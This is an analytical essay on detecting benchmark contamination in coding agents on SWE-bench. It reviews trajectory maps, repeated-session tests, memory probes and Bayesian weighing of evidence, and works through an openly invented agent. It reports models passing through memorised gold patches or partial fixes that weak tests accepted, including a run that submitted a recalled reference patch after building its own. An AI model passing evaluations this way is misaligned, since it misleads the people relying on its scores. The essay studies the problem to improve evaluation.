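### Experiments that would decide between memory and faulty tests

Intelligent CAT Lab has published the trajectories and prompt files, so other researchers can examine the 31 passes without rerunning the whole study. They should first run each of the 31 tasks about ten times with the standard plan and ten times without a plan, about 620 runs in total. Only tasks that an agent regularly solves without the plan and regularly fails with it need a special explanation.

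For those tasks, the researchers can use the failed runs to check whether a faulty test caused the failure. They can run the agent's reproduction test on the gold patch, where a sound test should pass. They can also grade every intermediate version of the agent's code with the official tests. If the agent had a correct patch and then changed it because its own test kept failing, the test caused the failure. This would not explain where the correct patch came from, since the agent could still have remembered it.

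To test for memorization, the evaluator can apply the usual probes to these tasks and check whether the successful runs without a plan contain details that the agent couldn't yet have read.

A larger experiment would test agents on old and new bugs from the same repositories, with the standard plan and without one. If agents without a plan succeed because they remember fixes, removing the plan should let them solve some of the old bugs they had failed, but few of the new ones. If the plan hurts performance by making agents write bad tests, removing it should let them solve similar shares of the failed tasks in both groups. The old and new bugs would need to be similarly difficult, and each model would need several runs in every condition because the effect involves only a few tasks per hundred.

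The same design would test the claim about Devstral-small if the prompt forbids running tests after the first edit and the evaluator discards runs that break this rule. A model that relies on remembered fixes should then do much better on the old bugs than on the new ones. If forbidding tests lowers Devstral-small's success rate by about the same amount on both, its success without validation does not come from having seen the benchmark.

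## Other ways of reading trajectories

Plan compliance measures how closely a run follows the steps a developer chose in advance. A good run can depart from those steps, and an agent that has memorized the fix can follow them perfectly. Researchers have therefore also compared runs with other agents' successful runs, repeated attempts by the same model, plans the agents wrote themselves, and the code the agents needed to read.

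### A map of successful runs

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, judged each run by how closely it resembled other runs that solved the same task. They collected 2,614 runs of the scaffold OpenHands, with eight models on 60 Verified tasks. They kept only tasks with at least five passing runs to serve as references, leaving 47 tasks and 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

A program labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration, a label that covers bookkeeping and reasoning. It then merges passing runs on the same task into a map. It treats two actions as the same if, for instance, they read overlapping parts of a file or run similar searches. On the `kernS` task, for example, if the passing runs all opened `kernS` first, they would share that step, and the map would branch where one run edited the function and another reproduced the crash.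 Each route through the map is one known way to solve the task. The map used to score a run never includes that run.

Four signals describe how well a run fits the map:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | Whether the run follows the most similar route in order, without many other steps | 0.20 |
| Coverage | The share of all points on the map that the run visits, in any order | 0.15 |
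| Coherence | Whether the run moves forward from exploring to editing to testing | 0.30 |
| Temporal profile | Whether the mix of work in each third of the run resembles the map's | 0.35 |

Coherence is

*F* / (*F* + *B*) · (1 − *r*/*T*),

where *F* and *B* are the numbers of forward and backward moves between kinds of work, *r* is the number of blind retries and *T* is the number of transitions between actions. A run that reads two files, edits one and tests it scores 1. A failed test that sends the agent back to reading code counts as a backward move, although people normally debug that way.

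Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot. In the main study, a random passing run outscored a random failing one 76.6% of the time. Comparing each run with its single most similar passing run did slightly better (80.5%). The map's advantage is that it shows where a run left the known routes.

The quality tiers come from a second score out of 100. Coverage of the most similar route contributes up to 25 points, coherence up to 25, and structural alignment up to 10. Another 30 depend on whether the run includes the same kinds of work as the reference, in a similar order. Passing the tests adds the last 10. A passing run is Ideal at 70 or more, Solid from 47 to 70, and a "Lucky Pass" below 47. The researchers took the cutoff of 47 from the pilot, where it separated passing runs from failing ones on the first score, but they don't show that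 it is meaningful on the second.

### What the Lucky Passes have in common

Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 were Ideal (20.2%), 785 Solid (69.1%) and 122 Lucky (10.7%). The Lucky share varied greatly between models:

| Model | Runs that passed (%) | Lucky share of passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6 | 19.4 |
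| GPT-4.1 | 59.9 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9 | 4.1 |

A set of rules sorts the Lucky Passes into five types:

| Type | Passes | Typical run |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | Repeated attempts until one worked |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | An apparently partial fix that the tests accepted |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | At most eight steps, with no testing |
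| Divergent but valid | 15 | A sensible route that the map didn't contain |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | A very long, unfocused search |

The word "lucky" is misleading because the score doesn't measure whether the agent would pass again. The data include about five runs of each model on each task, so the researchers could check whether a model with a Lucky Pass on a task tends to fail its other runs of that task.

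Some Lucky Passes were also careful work. On a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, GPT-5.2-Codex read the code, reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix, which are the four phases of the standard plan, in order. The run scored 37 because it covered only 11.3% of the reference route. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this type of Lucky Pass reflects gaps in the map. Excluding this type lowers the overall Lucky rate to 9.4%.

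They also report that 94.3% of Lucky Passes were missing verification. In their breakdown by type, only 57 of the 122 (47%) contained no verification at all, so the 94.3% must include runs that checked less than the reference runs did.

The incomplete implementations are harder to interpret. These runs covered only 16.7% of the reference on average, and Sahoo and colleagues infer from this that weak tests let partial fixes through. But a short correct fix can also have low coverage if the reference runs spent many steps on testing. Running stronger tests, such as those from SWE-ABS, on these 41 patches would show how many are incomplete.

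One task from Requests, a Python library for web requests, accounts for 16 of the Lucky Passes. In two of the passing runs described for this task, the agent never edited the source code, and in one of those it only wrote a script to reproduce the bug. A FAIL_TO_PASS test is supposed to fail on unrepaired code, so either the log is missing an edit or this task's tests can pass without a fix. The evaluator should find out which before using these runs to judge how an agent works.

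### Recalled fixes among the reference runs

The 19 minimal and unverified passes are the most obvious place to look for memorisation. They averaged 3.2 steps, and 17 of them came from Opus 4.6, including all six on one scikit-learn task. Sahoo and colleagues attribute them to overconfidence and don't test for memorisation.

Overconfidence may well be the better explanation. Opus 4.5 had no passes of this type, and two successive models from the same developer are unlikely to differ that much in their exposure to fixes several years old, though they could easily differ in how often they test their work. An evaluator would still want to check whether the issue revealed the fix in those six scikit-learn runs, and whether Opus 4.6 used any detail it hadn't yet read.

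A messy run can be better evidence of problem-solving than a clean one. On a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, GPT-5.2-Codex first searched `src/matplotlib`, but the code is in `lib/matplotlib`. It then found the right file, reproduced the problem and fixed it with one edit. AgentLens counts 12 of the run's 18 steps as wasted and classes the run as brute force. But searching the wrong directory suggests that the model didn't remember where the file was, and an agent that did remember would have scored higher by going straight there.

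The problem gets worse if the reference runs are contaminated. Suppose several models remember the `kernS` fix, so their runs open the function, make the edit and rerun the crashing string. Another agent that recalls the fix will match this map closely, have perfect coherence and probably rank as Ideal. An agent that has to search SymPy for the cause will lose points, and the extra files it reads may count as unnecessary exploration. This could easily happen on Verified, since Chen and colleagues found signs that each model they tested knew patch or test details for more than 18% of the tasks.

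If the reference runs are slow and thorough, the same recalled fix will match little of the map and may be rated Lucky. The tier therefore depends partly on which runs are in the map.

Sahoo and colleagues tested two changes to the reference runs. Excluding every run by the model being scored lowered most models' quality scores, by about two points on average, and largely preserved their ranking. This prevents a model's own habits from raising its score, but different models can memorize the same public fix. Excluding Lucky Passes from the maps raised the Lucky rate from 8.3% to 9.2%. (The starting rate differs from 10.7% because the researchers rebuilt the maps for this check.) This removes untidy reference runs but keeps direct ones, including any that reproduce a memorized fix.

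A better control would build the maps from runs in Chen and colleagues' disguised repositories, with the names translated back. If many Ideal runs dropped a tier under the new maps, the original maps probably favored runs by agents already familiar with the code. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) compares trajectories directly with each other instead of using reference maps. This shows how two runs differ, but the evaluator still has to work out whether the shorter one reflects skill or memory.

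### Solving the same task in separate sessions

A model that has memorised a fix should write much the same patch every time, whereas one that works it out may reach different solutions. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) used this idea to look for recall in Claude Opus 4.6. The model attempted nine Verified tasks five times each, with every attempt in a new conversation. It saw only the issue text and had no access to the repository, so these were single answers, not agent runs.

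The contamination score is

*CS* = 0.5*g* + 0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.2(1 − *σ*),

where *g* is the average similarity of the five patches to the gold patch, *d* is the average difference between pairs of patches, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the similarity to the gold patch. A score of 0.8 or more is high, and 0.6 to 0.8 is medium. Song chose the weights before running the experiment. The last column of the table comes from separate attempts in which Song applied the patches to the repositories and ran the tests.

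| Task | Difference between patches | Similarity to gold patch | Score | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5 of 5 |
| django-11099 | 0.000 | 0.911 | 0.956 | 5 of 5 |
| astropy-7606 | 0.002 | 0.283 | 0.641 | 0 of 5 |
| pytest-7571 | 0.581 | 0.414 | 0.529 | 0 of 5 |
| astropy-13236 | 0.451 | 0.297 | 0.509 | 0 of 5 |
| xarray-3151 | 0.714 | 0.394 | 0.457 | 0 of 5 |
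| django-10097 | 0.699 | 0.354 | 0.429 | 0 of 5 |
| scikit-learn-14894 | 0.592 | 0.211 | 0.406 | 0 of 5 |
| matplotlib-20488 | 0.557 | 0.093 | 0.368 | 0 of 5 |

On django-11451, the task about logging in without a username, all five patches were identical and matched the gold patch. The model took 4.5 seconds on average and wrote no analysis first. Song concludes that it recalled the fix, and reports a perfect separation between three contaminated tasks and six that the model reasoned about.

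The model could have taken this answer from the issue, which is a simpler explanation than memory. The user who reported the bug quoted the method and suggested returning early on the same condition that the gold patch uses. OpenAI had shown GPT-5.2 only a fragment of the issue that left out this suggestion, so GPT-5.2's answer was better evidence of memory.

The issue for django-11099 also proposes a fix, which changes both the start and the end of the pattern that checks usernames. The maintainers changed only the end. Song's five patches for this task were close to the gold patch but not identical. Checking whether those patches changed the start of the pattern would help show whether the model was following the issue or remembering the gold patch.

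Both fixes are also very short, which leaves little room for variety. Song ran the model at its lowest randomness setting, so its answers differed only because of small irregularities in the hardware and software. The answers for django-11451 averaged 154 tokens, which gave them far fewer places to diverge than the answers of more than 1,000 tokens for the six varied tasks.

The experiment also includes no task that the model solved by reasoning, since every attempt at the six "genuine" tasks failed. Wrong patches differ from the gold patch, and a patch can be wrong in many ways. The score may therefore have separated easy tasks from hard ones, but an evaluator needs to tell recalled passes from reasoned ones.

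The perfect separation also depends on labels that Song changed after seeing the results. Song originally listed django-11451, django-11099 and astropy-13236 as suspected cases because other models had reproduced material from them. When astropy-13236 scored low, Song moved it to the genuine group and moved astropy-7606 to the suspected group. With the original labels, two of the six tasks in the genuine group score higher than astropy-13236. A random ordering would separate the original groups at least this well about one time in 21, compared with one in 84 for the perfect separation of the revised groups.

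Reclassifying astropy-13236 is reasonable in itself, because the earlier evidence against it was weak and came from Opus 4.5, not Opus 4.6. But a test's accuracy can't be confirmed on labels that its own results helped to set. Astropy-7606 is more doubtful, since its nearly identical patches looked little like the gold patch and none could be applied to the code. Song suggests that the model had memorised a different solution, perhaps from a community discussion, but it may just have made the same mistake five times.

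Song also classifies an answer as having no reasoning if it opens with a patch and has fewer than 300 tokens, and as reasoning if it opens with analysis. This rule reportedly classified all 45 attempts correctly, but the answers for astropy-7606 count as having no reasoning despite averaging 473 tokens. In any case, a programmer who finds a suggested fix in the issue has little to analyse.

Repeated attempts could still be useful with better controls. The evaluator should choose tasks whose issues don't contain the fix. As with the memory probes, the evaluator should also include tasks with equally short fixes written after the model was trained, to account for obvious answers. The model should run at its normal randomness setting, and the comparison should include only tasks the model solves, since those are the results that need explaining.

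### Plans that agents write for themselves

An instructed plan tests whether the agent does what someone else told it to do. A declared plan, which the agent writes before starting, tests whether its actions match its own stated intentions. The runs that Oota and colleagues studied seldom kept their declared structure, meaning every checkable step in order, whether or not having a plan helped the model solve more tasks:

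| Model | Runs that kept the declared structure (%) | Solved without a plan (%) | Solved with its own plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.4 | 38.4 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5 | 17.9 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 12.7 | 12.6 |

DeepSeek-V4's 25.4% would be higher with partial credit. Its plans averaged 4.6 steps, and an agent with a 75% chance of carrying out each step in its proper place would complete a whole five-step plan only about 24% of the time. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25.6% for plans of four or five steps to 15.5% for plans of six or seven. Plan compliance gives credit for each phase, so the 25.4% isn't comparable with the scores of around 0.8 that DeepSeek-V3 achieved under the standard plan.

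The matching is also uncertain. Oota and colleagues checked it against two people on 100 runs from ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores. The program agreed only weakly with each person (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34), and the two people agreed with each other hardly more (0.35). Agreement on SWE-bench could be even lower, because "take the mug" is easier to match to an action than "understand how the parser handles brackets".

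Breaking a declared plan isn't necessarily a fault. An agent that planned to change one function may read the code and find the bug in another. It should then drop the plan, even though its run will count as a failure to keep the structure. Breaking an instruction to test the patch is harder to excuse, because nothing in the code makes testing less useful. A low declared-plan score is therefore weak evidence about whether the model would ignore instructions.

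Declared plans may be more useful for detecting memorization. If the agent writes its plan after seeing only the issue, any file, function or parameter the plan names must come from the issue, general knowledge or training. A plan for the `kernS` task that correctly specified which branch fails to set `kern` would be suspicious if the issue didn't mention that branch. With little extra work, the evaluator could collect such details and compare how often they appear in plans for old and new bugs.

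### Which code the agent had seen

To solve a problem from the code, an agent normally has to read the relevant parts of it. *ContextBench* (2026) measures whether agents do this on more than 1,100 tasks from Verified, Pro and two other benchmarks. Developers started from each gold patch and marked the code needed to make the fix. As a check, GPT-5 then tried to write a passing patch using only that code. If it failed, other developers revised the selection.

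The researchers recorded what each agent read and also had it state, before submitting, which code it considered essential. These are the results for four models in mini-SWE-agent on a 500-task subset:

| Model | Needed lines retrieved (%) | Retrieved lines that were needed (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8 | 37.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 | 60.6 | 30.1 | 47.2 |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4 | 48.5 | 40.2 |
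| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 52.9 | 36.4 |

The two models that retrieved more of the needed code solved more tasks. With only four models, this is weak evidence that reading more code caused the difference. Agents, especially those using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2, also often came across needed code and then didn't use it.

These averages don't show whether any particular pass came from memory. To judge that, the evaluator would have to measure how much of the needed code the agent had opened before its first edit in individual passing runs. A correct edit to code the agent hadn't seen would be worth investigating. An agent wouldn't need to have read everything the developers marked, because their selections include related functions that help explain the code. The agent may also have seen the crucial lines in the issue or in an error message.

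This kind of reference depends less on which solution is chosen than a map of successful runs does. For 82 tasks with two different passing patches, the researchers marked the needed code separately for each patch. The overlap between the two selections averaged 0.95, where 1 means identical. So an agent that took an unusual route, as GPT-5.2-Codex did on the Sphinx task, would usually still need to read the same code.

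### Searching the record for signs of recall

*DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can diagnose bugs in systems spread across several computers, also searches recorded trajectories for bug identifiers. A match can show that an agent looked up the answer. The researchers discarded the flagged attempts and repeated the tests until every bug had three unflagged ones. They point out that a model could recall a bug without mentioning its ID, so the search can't rule out memory.

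They therefore also questioned GPT-5.4 without tools or access to the code. For 66 bugs whose reports didn't name the faulty file or function, the model received the report with its ID, the report without its ID, or only the project and the ID. Comparing the first two shows whether the ID helps the model recall anything that the description alone doesn't. The researchers concluded that the model recovered less detail about the faulty code from the report or the ID than it found by exploring the repository. An evaluator could use the same three kinds of prompt for SWE-bench tasks.

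The record also shows when an agent edits a file it hasn't opened, which a check of plan compliance can miss. The grading instructions in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, treat such edits as usually a bad sign, and they can be careless guesses. Before attributing a successful edit to memory, the evaluator should check that the file isn't new and that the agent hadn't seen its contents in search results.

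Going straight to the right file is weaker evidence, because finding the file is only part of the work. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), where agents must find and fix bugs on their own, they often edited a file that the gold fix also changes but did not repair the bug.

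## Reaching a verdict from compliance and the other checks

OpenAI detected contamination in two models without measuring plan compliance. It caught Gemini 3 Flash reciting a fix when it had only the task's ID, and GPT-5.2 recalling a parameter from a later release of Django. These cases contradict a literal reading of Liu and colleagues' claim that, without measuring plan compliance, it is "impossible to assess" whether an agent reached a solution through correct strategic reasoning or through contamination or overfitting.

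The claim is more plausible if it means only that a pass doesn't show why the agent succeeded and that compliance helps to explain why. This reading assumes that an agent that reasons soundly will carry out the instructed phases, while one that recalls the fix will skip some of them. High compliance would then point to reasoning and low compliance to recall. Liu and colleagues don't state this argument, but they rely on it when they treat passes without reproduction or validation as possible signs of contamination.

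### Sound work that skips a phase

The `kernS` report nearly identifies the bug, so an engineer who knows SymPy could open the function and fix it without first reproducing the crash. The work scores 0.83 on compliance if the engineer then tests the fix and 0.63 if not, although the reasoning behind the fix is the same.

Some models also do well with hardly any tests of their own. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files but solved more Verified tasks than Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote them on 97.6% of the tasks and solved 63.4%. That comparison is less useful because GPT-5.2 had memorized some fixes, but each model wrote tests about as often on the tasks it failed as on those it solved. MiniMax M2, for example, wrote them on 99.0% of the tasks it solved and 97.9% of those it failed.

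An agent can also do work that the labels don't capture. Liu and colleagues identify tests in code that an agent runs on the fly by signals such as assertions, which are statements that stop the program if a condition is false. But in the study of agent-written tests, the files contained more statements that print a value than assertions. An agent that runs the crashing string and prints the result has reproduced the bug, but a rule based on assertions might not count it.

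Liu and colleagues write that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial". If so, an agent's departure from the plan is weak evidence against its reasoning.

### Recalled fixes that go through every phase

Song's experiment gives some support to the idea that recall skips steps, since the answers that looked recalled contained no analysis. But the model in that experiment had no plan to follow. SWE-agent's prompt includes instructions to reproduce the bug and validate the patch, and a model may follow them even if it already knows the answer. Song also concedes that a developer could train a model to write out reasoning before a memorised answer.

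In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a SWE-bench run in which the model derived, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to "recall" the reference patch at the end. Its final patch contained exactly the same helper functions as the reference. A run like this could get the full compliance score of 1. It is hard to classify because the model might have passed with its own solution, but the patch it submitted apparently came from memory.

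### Compliance out of habit

A model can also comply because its training included many successful runs that followed the standard order. Devstral-small kept to that order when it had no plan, and even when it was given a plan that put patching first. Its high compliance is therefore no evidence that it reasoned about a particular bug or recalled the fix.

Liu and colleagues recognise this problem, so they treat a skipped phase as a possible sign of contamination in some parts of their paper and a complete run as a possible sign in others. Both suspicions are reasonable, so the compliance score alone can't settle whether contamination happened.

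### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what an evaluator should expect under each explanation. It omits leaks and weak tests because the evaluator deals with them first.

| Explanation | Standard-plan compliance | Altered plans | Memory probes | Renamed code | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | Any level, depending on the bug | Adopts sensible changes | No better than on fresh fixes | Slightly lower score, since names carry information | Same score if equally difficult |
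| Recall of the gold patch | Low if the agent goes straight to the fix | Still passes when the plan leaves out testing | Reproduces the fix | Lower score if the names triggered the memory | Lower score |
| Recall of a successful run | High | Repeats the steps of that run | Reproduces the fix | Lower score if the names triggered the memory | Lower score |
| Overfitting to a workflow | High if the plan matches the routine | Keeps its usual steps | No better than on fresh fixes | Little change | Little change unless the routine doesn't suit the task |
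| Overfitting to the repositories | Any level | No particular effect | Names files and functions but not the fix | Lower score, more searching | Same score in the same repositories, lower in others |

Recall of the gold patch tends to lower compliance, while overfitting to the standard workflow raises it, so no single threshold can detect both. Flagging every run that scores below 0.7 would catch an agent that opens one file, types a remembered fix and submits it. It would also flag DeepSeek-V3's run on the Django task, which looked like an ordinary search, and miss nearly all of Devstral-small's habitual runs. Flagging runs above 0.9 instead would catch those habitual runs, but it would also flag a lot of careful work and miss the remembered fix. Problem-solving can produce a score on either side of any threshold.

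The other columns are more useful because they compare the agent's behaviour before and after a change. A model that recites old fixes much more often than new ones has memorised some of the old ones, whatever workflow it follows. Keeping the same steps under several different plans shows that the agent has a routine, whether or not it has also memorised fixes. Chen and colleagues found lower scores when the code was disguised. The disguise may have prevented the agent from recalling the fix or from using its familiarity with the repository, and testing it on new bugs from the same repositories can help to separate these explanations.

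More than one row can apply to the same agent. Devstral-small clearly has a routine, and it may also remember some of the fixes.

### How much a skipped phase should change the verdict

A skipped phase may be weak evidence that an agent recalled a fix, even if agents skip phases more often when they recall one. The more often agents also skip phases when they reason, the weaker the evidence.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 passes, 200 (20%) from recall and 800 from reasoning, and it skips reproduction in 40% of the recalled passes and 30% of the reasoned ones. That gives 80 recalled and 240 reasoned passes without reproduction. A pass picked at random from these 320 has a 25% probability (80/320) of being recalled. The probability was 20% before the evaluator looked at the phases, so knowing that the agent skipped reproduction barely changes it.

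Suppose the evaluator asks the model for each patch without showing it the code, and the model reproduces the patch word for word for 60% of the recalled passes and 1% of the reasoned ones. The matches then come from 120 recalled passes and 8 reasoned ones, so a match raises the probability that the pass was recalled from 20% to 120/128, or about 94%.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

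odds of recall after the evidence = odds before × *P*(evidence | recall) / *P*(evidence | reasoning)

The odds start at 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. The skip multiplies them by 40/30, about 1.3, and the successful probe multiplies them by 60.

An average over many passes has the same weakness. With these rates, the agent would skip reproduction in 30% of passes if none came from recall and in 32% if a fifth of them did. In a sample of 400 passes, chance can easily move the skip rate by four points in either direction, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent had recalled the fix in none of the passes or in a fifth of them.

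Skipping the reproduction phase is stronger evidence of recall if the model almost always reproduces bugs when it reasons. If it skipped the phase in only 2% of reasoned passes but in 40% of recalled ones, a skip would raise the probability of recall to 83%. But a model that reproduces bugs so consistently would probably also reproduce most bugs whose fixes it remembers. If it skipped the phase in 4% of recalled passes, the probability would rise only to 33%. Liu and colleagues can't supply the real rates because they don't know which passes came from recall. Researchers could measure these rates on an open model by training it on the fixes for some new bugs and then observing how it works on those bugs.

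The 94% figure also depends on the optimistic assumption that a model able to recite a fix will rarely work it out from the code during the run. If the model did so in another 80 of the 800 reasoned passes, the probe would succeed on 88 of them, and a success would raise the probability of recall to only 58%. Testing the model on fresh fixes won't show whether this happened, so the evaluator still has to read the trajectory.

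A failed probe doesn't rule out recall either. In the example, it lowers the probability of recall from 20% to 9%. Anthropic used a similar test to estimate how much of BrowseComp, a benchmark on finding obscure information on the web, Mythos Preview could have memorised. Without tools or extended reasoning, the model answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers contained long deductions, so Anthropic considers 15.1%, the share of questions it answered correctly in short responses, a better upper bound. This kind of test is less reliable for bug fixes, because a model may recall a fix only after seeing the code around it.

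### Why the evaluator can't simply multiply the results

A skip multiplies the odds of recall by 1.3, and a successful probe multiplies them by 60. When both occur, the two factors can be multiplied together only if the signs are independent within each group. That means a reasoned pass with a successful probe is no more likely to lack reproduction than any other reasoned pass, and likewise for recalled passes. If they are independent, the odds are multiplied by about 80, which gives a 95% probability of recall.

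A skipped reproduction and a successful probe are unlikely to be independent. When a bug is obvious and has a one-line fix, an agent has little reason to reproduce it, and a model is also more likely to guess the exact patch. Suppose the eight reasoned passes with a successful probe were all bugs of this kind, and the agent skipped reproduction on every one. Of the 120 recalled passes with a successful probe, 40%, or 48, lack reproduction. The probability of recall given both signs is then 48/56, or 86%. The skip raised the probability when it was the only evidence, but here it lowers it from 94%, because among passes with a successful probe, the reasoned ones skip reproduction more often than the recalled ones.

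Counting nearly the same test twice is a bigger mistake. If an evaluator words the patch probe in two ways and treats the successes as independent, the calculated probability of recall is 99.9%. But if the second version succeeds exactly when the first does, it adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 94%. Song's signs of recall may overlap in the same way. In the 45 attempts, the answers whose patches hardly varied were exactly the ones without analysis, and they were also the quickest. A short, obvious fix could produce all three signs without any recall.

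The probability of seeing both signs is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second among cases that already show the first. For reasoned passes, the evaluator can estimate this by counting how often both signs occur together on fresh bugs. For recalled passes, the evaluator usually has no set of known cases to count, so it is safer to use the probes to choose which runs to read than to combine them into a single probability.

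### The whole procedure on one invented agent

Heron is an invented agent that passes 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All the figures for it are invented too.

The evaluator first deletes later commits, blocks the web and sets up a fresh environment for grading. Heron then attempts every task five times. The evaluator will try to explain the first attempt and use the other four to see which of its steps recur. Heron passes 390 tasks on the first attempt, ten fewer than before. The drop may be chance, but the evaluator can be fairly confident that no pass comes from a copied fix.

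The evaluator must check the tests next, before comparing old and new tasks, because faulty tests in either set could produce a gap. Of Heron's 390 passes, 50 are on tasks whose tests require something the issue doesn't mention. The evaluator runs stronger tests on the other 340 patches and reads the 50 that fail. Of these, 30 are wrong, 10 are debatable, and 10 are correct but failed because the new tests were too strict. Removing the wrong and debatable patches leaves 300 passes with fair tests and apparently correct patches.

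The evaluator then asks Heron's model for the fixes to those 300 tasks, without giving it tools. It reproduces the changed lines for 45 of them. It also reproduces 3 of 150 fixes (2%) that the same projects made after its training ended. Two percent of 300 is six, so about six of the 45 are probably lucky guesses.

A program that labels the phases of every run flags 20 more passing runs in which Heron skipped a phase it usually carries out or edited a file it hadn't opened. Comparing Heron's runs with other agents' successful ones, as Sahoo and colleagues did, could flag more.

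Two people now read all 65 of these runs, the 50 passes on tasks with overly strict tests, and a random 50 of the remaining 235. They look for specific details that Heron used before it had seen anything that could have suggested them. Neither reader knows which group a run comes from or what the other thinks. When Song instead showed a second copy of Claude Opus 4.6 the first copy's 15 findings in a small code-review experiment, the second copy confirmed all of them, including arguable ones. In its audit of Pro, OpenAI had its engineers judge each task themselves before using the automated analysis.

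The evaluator calls a pass doubtful if the patch is wrong or if Heron appears to have used a remembered detail of the fix. The lower count includes only clear cases, and the upper count adds the unclear ones.

| Group of passes | Passes | Doubtful, lower count | Doubtful, upper count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch is wrong or arguably wrong | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Official tests are too strict | 50 | 15 | 25 |
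| Model can recite the fix | 45 | 18 | 30 |
| Skipped phase or edit to an unopened file | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| All others | 235 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 390 | 65 | 125 |

The 25 in the row for all other passes comes from the random sample, in which the readers found one unclear run in 50. With that result, the true rate could be as high as about 11%, or 25 of the 235. The evaluator can therefore report that between 17% and 32% of Heron's passes are doubtful.

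Heron might have solved some of the doubtful tasks even without its memory of them. To estimate how many it would have failed, the evaluator disguises the code of the 300 tasks that Heron patched correctly and compares the results with repeat attempts on the original code. Repeat attempts are needed because some of Heron's first passes were lucky and would not all recur. Heron solves 285 of the tasks on average in the repeat attempts and 267 with disguised code, a drop of six percentage points. On 100 fresh bugs that Heron had also solved once, the same disguise lowers its success rate by two points. The other four points, or about 12 tasks, may therefore depend on Heron having seen the tasks before. This estimate is rough because the two-point drop on the fresh bugs is only two tasks.

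Finally, the evaluator changes the plan. Heron still reproduces the bug before patching, whether it has no plan or a plan that tells it to patch first. To see whether this routine does harm, the evaluator gives Heron 60 feature requests and tells it not to write reproduction scripts. Heron writes them anyway for 50 of the requests. When the scaffold blocks the scripts, Heron solves just as many tasks with a third fewer actions. Heron's overfitting to this workflow wastes effort but doesn't lower its score here. The count of doubtful passes stays the same, because a fixed routine doesn't make a correct patch suspect.

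For Heron, phase labels and unopened files revealed between two and five doubtful passes that the memory probe had missed. Because these figures are invented, we can't use them to estimate how much a compliance check would add for a real agent. An evaluator who follows this procedure can count the doubtful passes that only the phase labels revealed, and should publish that number.

### What to publish

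The evaluator should publish the score from the sealed environment alongside the range for doubtful passes, without subtracting one from the other. For Heron, the evaluator would report a score of 390 out of 500, state that between 65 and 125 of those passes are doubtful, and include the table showing why. The report should also describe the routine and give compliance separately for each plan.

Readers also need to know which tasks the evaluator flagged and how the result changes without them. ddxgz objects that Anthropic gave neither the list of flagged tasks nor the score without them when it announced that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Raghavendra and colleagues thought the headline scores excluded the flagged problems, but in its footnote Anthropic mentions the exclusion only in connection with the model's lead over Opus 4.6. Publishing the scores with and without the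 flagged problems would have prevented the confusion.

The system card for Mythos Preview is a better example to follow. It plots the pass rates of three models at every threshold of Anthropic's memorisation filter, along with the number of problems that remain. As the filter loosens and flagged problems return, the pass rates of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 fall, while that of Mythos Preview stays roughly level. Anthropic notes that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems, which the other two models couldn't solve. A score at a single threshold would not have shown this pattern. The plots are less useful for judging how much memorisation raised Mythos Preview's score. If the flagged problems are harder, removing them should have raised its score, but a model that already passes 94% of the tasks in Verified has little room to improve.

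The evaluator should also state the rules for calling a pass doubtful and when they were set. Song moved two tasks between groups after seeing the results, and readers could tell only because the paper reports the original labels. The report should also include the memory probe's success rate on fresh fixes.

Other researchers will want the prompts, patches and trajectories to check the readers' judgements. But a model trained on successful trajectories from Verified could learn to repeat them. After its own audit, OpenAI recommended password-protecting benchmark data and adding canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that developers can search for to keep a file out of their training data. The evaluator can protect the trajectories in the same ways and publish the counts, task IDs and labels openly.
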